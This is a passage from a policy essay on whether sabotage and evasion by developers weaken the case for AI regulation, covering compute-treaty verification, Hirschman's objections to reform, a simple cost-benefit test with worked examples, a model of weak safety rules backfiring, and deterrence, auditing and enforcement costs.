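Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. The 2024 work had implied a total improvement of about 22,000 times over ten years, but for very small runs the improvement might be only 20 times. Most of the gain at larger sizes came from a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This is mildly reassuring about secret projects, because those with the least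 compute would benefit least. But it also means that progress can come in sudden jumps, which would give a regulator little time to react.

Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a given sum buys grows about 1.3-fold each year. Combined with a threefold gain in training efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given model almost fourfold each year.

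A hundredfold fall in the number of chips needed would change both of the earlier probabilities. A project that once needed 10,000 H100s would need 100, and at 2025 prices the chips would cost about $3 million instead of about $310 million. Intelligence agencies can probably find the larger cluster but may well miss the smaller one. Suppose that 20 organisations could afford the first project and 2,000 the second, and that each has one chance in a thousand of trying. The chance of at least one attempt then rises from 2 per cent to about 86 per cent. If the smaller project also needs five people instead of 50, its yearly chance of exposure falls from 39 per cent to 5 per cent. These inputs are again invented, but both changes favour the violator.

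The treaty's technical staff could respond by lowering the limits, and in an emergency the draft lets them do so immediately for 30 days. They could not keep lowering them forever. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible.

That is why the treaty bans research as well as large training runs. If the ban slowed the yearly fall from threefold to, say, 1.2-fold, a hundredfold fall would take 25 years instead of four. In the long run the treaty therefore depends more on stopping research than on counting chips, but Scher found the research ban the hardest part to verify. Inspectors could interview the few thousand leading researchers and track where they work, but a small group with ordinary computers might escape notice.

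Keeping track of researchers will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of their work. In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI kept accelerating its own progress without additional chips or human researchers. He warns that this result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. His model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which might slow progress. But if AI systems could do most of the research, a violator might need hardly any human experts. Inspectors would then have to find out what every powerful AI system was working on, which Scher considers much harder than tracking people.

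## Does the prospect of sabotage weaken the case for regulation?

It does, because a rule that people undermine protects the public less than one they obey. But a rule can lose much of its benefit and still be worth having. For a particular AI rule, that depends on how much of the benefit sabotage would remove and what harm the rule itself might cause.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

In a lecture at the University of Michigan, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) began to classify the standard objections to reform. His 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* described three of them. *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), defines a reform as futile if it would not dent the problem, perverse if it would make the problem worse, and a source of jeopardy if it would endanger something else of value. Hirschman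 wrote in *The American Prospect* that these claims had recurred since the French Revolution.

The futility objection to AI rules is that people will get round them. Jeremy Howard made this objection when he called limits on training compute impossible to enforce. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

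The best reply is that a rule can be useful without stopping everybody. American export controls, for instance, make advanced chips scarce in China despite smuggling. Supporters of a rule only have to show that it prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. This reply is weaker for a ban that a single violator could defeat, though even that ban might delay a catastrophe for years.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the perversity objection in 2023, arguing that a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries. Illegal laboratories would then appear inside the countries that had paused, using computers abroad to avoid detection, and the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. Chips would also keep improving. Belrose assumed that performance for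 a given price doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times higher after ten. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could suddenly become much more capable, and researchers would have little time to find and correct its faults.

Much of this depends on how governments design the pause. If a treaty covered the main chip-making countries and kept new chips in monitored facilities, hidden laboratories would have fewer computers. Officials could also lift the limits in stages. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to a careful timetable, because countries that had paused would be under pressure to resume as their rivals caught up. That prediction is reasonable for a pause by a few countries, but much less convincing for a duty to report safety incidents, since few developers would hide their work to avoid filing reports.

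Belrose also argued that safety researchers need powerful models to test their ideas on. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models like GPT-4. The objection is weaker against a later pause, which would leave them better models to study, but they still could not test their methods on the systems that worry them most.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made several objections to regulation through short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager tells her to work only on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos and piercings, because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes this problem. In another, the United States bans most AI work and some of its researchers move to India and Australia. Within four years the world faces the same danger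 as before, except that the countries least concerned about safety now do the research.

1a3orn describes the stories as archetypes more than predictions, but strongly expects more than one of these patterns to appear if governments regulate AI heavily. The stories aren't evidence of how likely that is, but they describe a real problem, because regulators often write rules for the dangers they already know about. A law can avoid Alice's problem by letting developers choose their own tests, as California's largely does, but then a company may choose easy ones.

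Neither of these stories involves sabotage, since Alice's company and the researchers who emigrate all obey the law. A legislator would have to consider these harms even if sabotage were impossible.

1a3orn also raises the jeopardy objection, in a story where a licensing law shuts down useful open-source models and three AI companies come to dominate the American economy. Belrose fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule adapts Hirschman's categories to arguments against precautions in constitutional law. He describes a jeopardy argument as a claim that a precaution would do more harm than good because of the other risks it creates.

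As Vermeule describes it, answering a jeopardy argument means comparing the risks. A reporting duty for a few large companies gives a government little new power, whereas the power to inspect every large computer in the world would be much more dangerous in the wrong hands. Supporters of an international ban reply that uncontrolled AI could also lead to tyranny, but this shows only that both choices carry a risk.

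Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity objections are hard to combine, because a reform that changes nothing cannot also make matters much worse. Someone who says that a compute cap would not slow anyone down cannot consistently add that it would let criminals take the lead. But they could consistently say that a cap would slow careful developers and not reckless ones, which is a more serious objection than either futility or perversity alone.

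Hirschman found that reformers also argue in predictable ways, such as claiming that disaster is imminent unless their reform passes. Supporters of AI rules often make this claim. A predictable argument can still be correct, so putting it in one of his categories does not refute it.

### A simple test

Regulation is worthwhile if the benefit that survives sabotage is greater than the costs:

(1 − s)B > C + E + D

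B is the harm the rule would prevent if everyone complied, and s is the share of that benefit lost to sabotage. C is the cost of compliance, E is the cost of enforcement, and D is any new harm the rule causes, for example by driving activity into hiding or giving the public false assurance. Evasion reduces the benefit in the same way as sabotage, so a legislator should include it in s.

Suppose B is 100, C is 20, E is 10 and D is 15, all measured in the same unit. The costs total 45, so the rule produces a net gain of 55 without sabotage and is worth having as long as s is below 0.55. If saboteurs destroyed half its benefit, the rule would still produce a net gain of 5.

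If saboteurs destroyed all of the benefit, society would be worse off by 45 than if it had never made the rule. The harm of 100 would not be an additional loss, because it would have happened without the rule too. A company that hides a dangerous incident from a regulator could have hidden it just as easily without a regulator. Someone willing to sabotage a rule can usually do the same damage without one, so sabotage mostly removes benefits. Only C, E and D can leave society worse off than it was before.

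The prospect of sabotage is therefore a better reason to keep those three costs low than to have no rule. A reporting duty with the same benefit and total costs of 5 would be worth having until s reached 0.95.

Legislators can't know s in advance, but they can use an average. If an organised group has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the whole benefit, and there is otherwise no sabotage, the average value of s is 0.1. The rule in the example then has an expected net gain of 45. Regulation can make sense even when sabotage is likely.

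However, treating D as fixed makes the test too favourable to some rules. False assurance does the most harm when a rule has failed and nobody knows, because people take risks they would otherwise avoid. The next table compares a fixed D of 15 with a D that rises steadily from 5 with no sabotage to 65 when the rule has failed completely.

| Share of benefit lost (s) | Net result if D stays at 15 | Net result if D rises from 5 to 65 |
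|---|---|---|
| 0 | +55 | +65 |
| 0.25 | +30 | +25 |
| 0.5 | +5 | −15 |
| 0.75 | −20 | −55 |
| 1 | −45 | −95 |

In the last column, the rule stops being worthwhile when s reaches about 0.41, and total failure does more than twice as much harm. How much the public relies on a rule can therefore matter as much as how many people break it. A failure that everyone can see also does less harm, because the government can repair or repeal the rule and people can take their own precautions.

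### When one violation is enough

In a weakest-link regime, s is roughly the chance that somebody succeeds in breaking the rule. If there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one defector among 10,000 capable people, as in the illustration, and we assume that the defector succeeds, the rule in the example fails the test.

But a ban that might prevent human extinction would have a much larger B. If B were 1,000 and C, E and D still added up to 45, the ban would be worth having as long as s was below 0.955. C, E and D would probably be much higher too, because a ban on large training runs and on research would delay useful technology, require inspectors in many countries and give someone the power to enforce it. If C were 300, E 100 and D 200, the limit on s would fall to 0.4 and the ban would again not be worth having.

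People who agree about the chance of a violation can therefore disagree completely about a ban. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, so it would make B far larger than any ordinary economic cost. Belrose thinks alignment is going well, which makes B smaller. He also regards permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself, which could make D enormous. Better estimates of s would not settle their disagreement.

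Delay also has value, even if somebody eventually breaks the ban. Suppose a ban would hold for twenty years, and researchers could use that time to make AI safer. If those years were worth 400 of the 1,000, a violation would destroy only 60 per cent of the benefit. With a 63 per cent chance of a violation, the average value of s would be about 0.38, and the ban would narrowly pass.

### When only careful developers obey

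Sabotage can make a rule harmful, not just less useful, if the rule lets reckless developers overtake careful ones. Suppose that, without a rule, a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of being the first to build a very powerful system, and a reckless one has a 20 per cent chance. The careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the reckless developer's has a 30 per cent chance. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 10 per cent.

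Now suppose that a safety rule cuts the risk to 2 per cent for any developer who obeys it. If everyone obeys, the overall risk is 2 per cent. If only careful developers obey, and the rule slows them so much that they come first only half the time, the overall risk rises to 16 per cent. In the test's terms, s is 1 because the whole 8-point benefit is lost, and D is the further 6 points of risk.

In this example, the rule helps careless developers take the lead, and they then do harm they would not otherwise have done. This is the main exception to the claim that saboteurs could do the same damage anyway. It can happen without a conspiracy, or even a crime, if the careless developers work in a country that never adopted the rule.

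Whether a rule still reduces the overall risk depends on how much it delays careful developers. In the example, it does so as long as they come first more than about 71 per cent of the time, so they can lose only a little of their lead. Reporting an incident takes some staff time but need not hold up a new model for long, whereas a unilateral pause could eliminate their entire lead. Regulators can also direct their inspections at the developers least likely to comply, instead of asking for more paperwork from those who already cooperate.

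### How a weak rule can backfire without any sabotage

Even a rule that everybody obeys can make AI less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari proved this with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model with a certain level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a specialist that builds an application for clinical notes.

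The researchers assume that customers pay more for a safer product and that the two companies share the revenue in fixed proportions. A company's costs rise with the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both, and nobody in the model cheats. Each company then does whatever is most profitable, and the developer can predict how the specialist will respond. A company that would lose money by complying leaves the market, and then neither company earns anything.

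In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. If the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Laufer and colleagues then suppose that the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it stops paying for safety. The specialist adds the whole 0.49 because it can still make a tiny profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before.

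If revenue is split equally, the formulas give a larger drop for a weaker minimum, such as 0.38. The final column below goes beyond the published model by showing what would happen if the specialist secretly ignored its minimum and added only the amount that suited it, while the developer still expected it to obey.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Total if the specialist secretly cheats |
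|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | No rule to break |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

When the rule applies only to the specialist, cheating leaves the product half as safe as it would have been with no rule, because the developer has cut back on safety, trusting the specialist to comply. The specialist also has a strong motive to cheat, since cheating would make its profit more than twelve times higher under the 0.49 minimum. The developer's misplaced trust is the simplest form of false assurance, and it shows why D can rise with s.

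Rules for both companies work much better. Total safety doubles if both comply, and even if the specialist cheats, the product is still safer than with no rule. Each company's profit also rises by a third when both obey, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rule, each company wants the other to add more safety but cannot rely on it to do so. The rule makes their commitments credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

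Laufer and colleagues found that this effect extends beyond one example. In the simple version of their model, some weak minimum for the specialist alone will backfire for any split of the revenue in which both companies get a share. In a later version, where the companies can also spend money on performance, some weak rule backfires whenever both would invest in performance and safety without a rule, provided that their costs follow the same general pattern. A rule can backfire in this model only if its minimum is no higher than the level of safety the market would provide anyway, and a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires.

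These results are about imaginary companies and use no data from real ones. The model has one developer and mostly one specialist, so it leaves out competition. It represents safety as a single number and assumes that the specialist can only increase it, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

The assumption that customers pay for safety matters most for catastrophic risks. A hospital will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay more for an AI model that is less useful to terrorists, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If the market provides no safety of a particular kind, a weak rule can't reduce it. The frontier laws in California and New York also place their duties on developers, and this model predicts that such rules don't backfire. The model is a better argument against the laws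 Howard recommends, which regulate only the uses of AI.

Weak rules might also do harm by making people think the problem is solved. Michael Dickens (2026), who wants an international ban on superintelligence, asks in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* whether modest laws help to bring one about. Such laws might make stronger rules seem more normal, or they might reduce support for them. Dickens finds the evidence unclear in both directions, so it would be a mistake to assume that every weak rule has a large D.

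### Making sabotage harder

Governments can lower s by making violators more likely to be caught. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents much crime. For AI, this suggests that hiring more inspectors would be more useful than making fines much larger.

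Most of that research is about street crime, and a company with lawyers and accountants may respond differently. Suppose a company that cares only about money would gain $50 million by hiding a safety incident. A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain, and with a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine would need to be more than $100 million. Certainty of detection matters most when the penalty is large enough to notice, and the maximum penalties in the state frontier laws may be too small for the richest developers.

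Neither kind of deterrence works well on someone who wants to destroy a rule on principle and is ready to go to prison. Regulators have to make that person's plan fail, for instance by keeping a second set of measuring equipment that he can't reach.

Monitoring is cheaper when there are only a few places to watch, and it leaves fewer gaps. Inspectors could count advanced chips more easily at TSMC's factories than in thousands of data centres. But saboteurs would also know where to concentrate, and one corrupt official at a factory could do more damage than many in scattered offices.

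Several independent checks would reduce this danger. If three checks each miss 30 per cent of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 3 per cent of violations will get past all three. But their mistakes are often related. Three agencies that rely on the same company's report will all accept any lie in it, so at least one of them needs its own source of information.

Employees can be that source. If legal protection raised each person's yearly chance of exposing a secret project from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance that someone in a team of 50 would expose it within a year would rise from about 39 to 78 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in individual willingness can make exposure much more likely in a big team, though the same increase would do much less to expose a conspiracy of three executives.

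Protection may not persuade people to come forward if they expect to lose their careers, so American securities law also pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward for AI employees would cost little when there was nothing to report, though it could attract exaggerated claims and make colleagues less willing to discuss safety problems openly.

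Outside audits are useful if the auditor has no reason to please the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In the experiment, some plants instead received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' honesty. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

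This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers compared similar plants under two systems at the same time. It supports paying AI auditors from a common fund rather than letting developers choose them. But Gujarat's inspectors could measure chimney smoke with well-understood equipment, while AI auditors don't yet have an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Even an honest auditor could therefore give false assurance if the test is poor.

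People's attitude to a rule can also affect whether they obey it. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, even after Tyler took account of their fear of punishment. Residents were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate if they thought the procedures were fair, whether or not they liked the result.

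Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this field in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017). They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to comply, but found little proof that fair treatment causes compliance. Law-abiding people may simply view the police more favourably. Tyler's respondents were also reporting their own conduct. An AI company deciding whether to disclose an incident is also in a very different position from a motorist.

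Fair procedures are still worth having, because they add little burden. A regulator can publish its reasons, let developers appeal, protect their trade secrets and treat large and small companies according to the risks they create. These measures should help most with Braithwaite's resistant defiers. Dismissive defiers will probably not change their minds, but they may find it harder to recruit accomplices if most developers think the regulator is reasonable.

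### The price of enforcement

Each of these measures has a cost, and some could increase the sabotage they are meant to prevent. A new enforcement measure is worthwhile only if the benefit it protects is greater than its cost and any harm it causes. In the earlier example, where B is 100, suppose that closer monitoring of data centres would cut s from 0.4 to 0.3. This would protect 10 units of benefit, so the monitoring would be worthwhile if it cost 8. But if it also angered enough engineers to push s back up to 0.35, it would protect only 5 units, and the government should not adopt it.

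Resentment is more likely when monitoring affects people who have done nothing dangerous. Inspectors in a few large data centres would mainly meet professional staff who are used to security checks. Monitoring home computers would affect millions of people and require a government to inspect machines that also hold private letters and photographs. Even researchers who support compute limits think such monitoring would be wrong.

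Governments can check compliance in ways that intrude less on privacy. Inspectors could confirm the number and location of chips without reading the data on them, and the law could forbid them to pass information to the police or tax authorities. Such limits make regulation less threatening, but they also make it easier for a determined violator to avoid detection. A government that wants to stop every violation will eventually have to choose between protecting privacy and fully enforcing the rule.

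If a rule still works with some cheating, the government can protect privacy and accept a higher s. An incident-reporting system that misses one report in ten may be better than one that catches them all by reading every employee's messages. This compromise is harder under a weakest-link regime such as a global ban, because a single missed violation could be fatal. Enforcers of a ban therefore have more reason to use intrusive surveillance, which makes Belrose's fear of tyranny harder to dismiss.

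If a legislature withdraws a bill because a group of developers threatens to wreck its reporting system, other groups will learn that such threats work, and the next bill may face more of them. This is a reason to give less weight to a threat than to an equally likely failure with an innocent cause, such as a shortage of trained inspectors. It doesn't justify passing a rule that would certainly fail, because the public would still have to pay for it.
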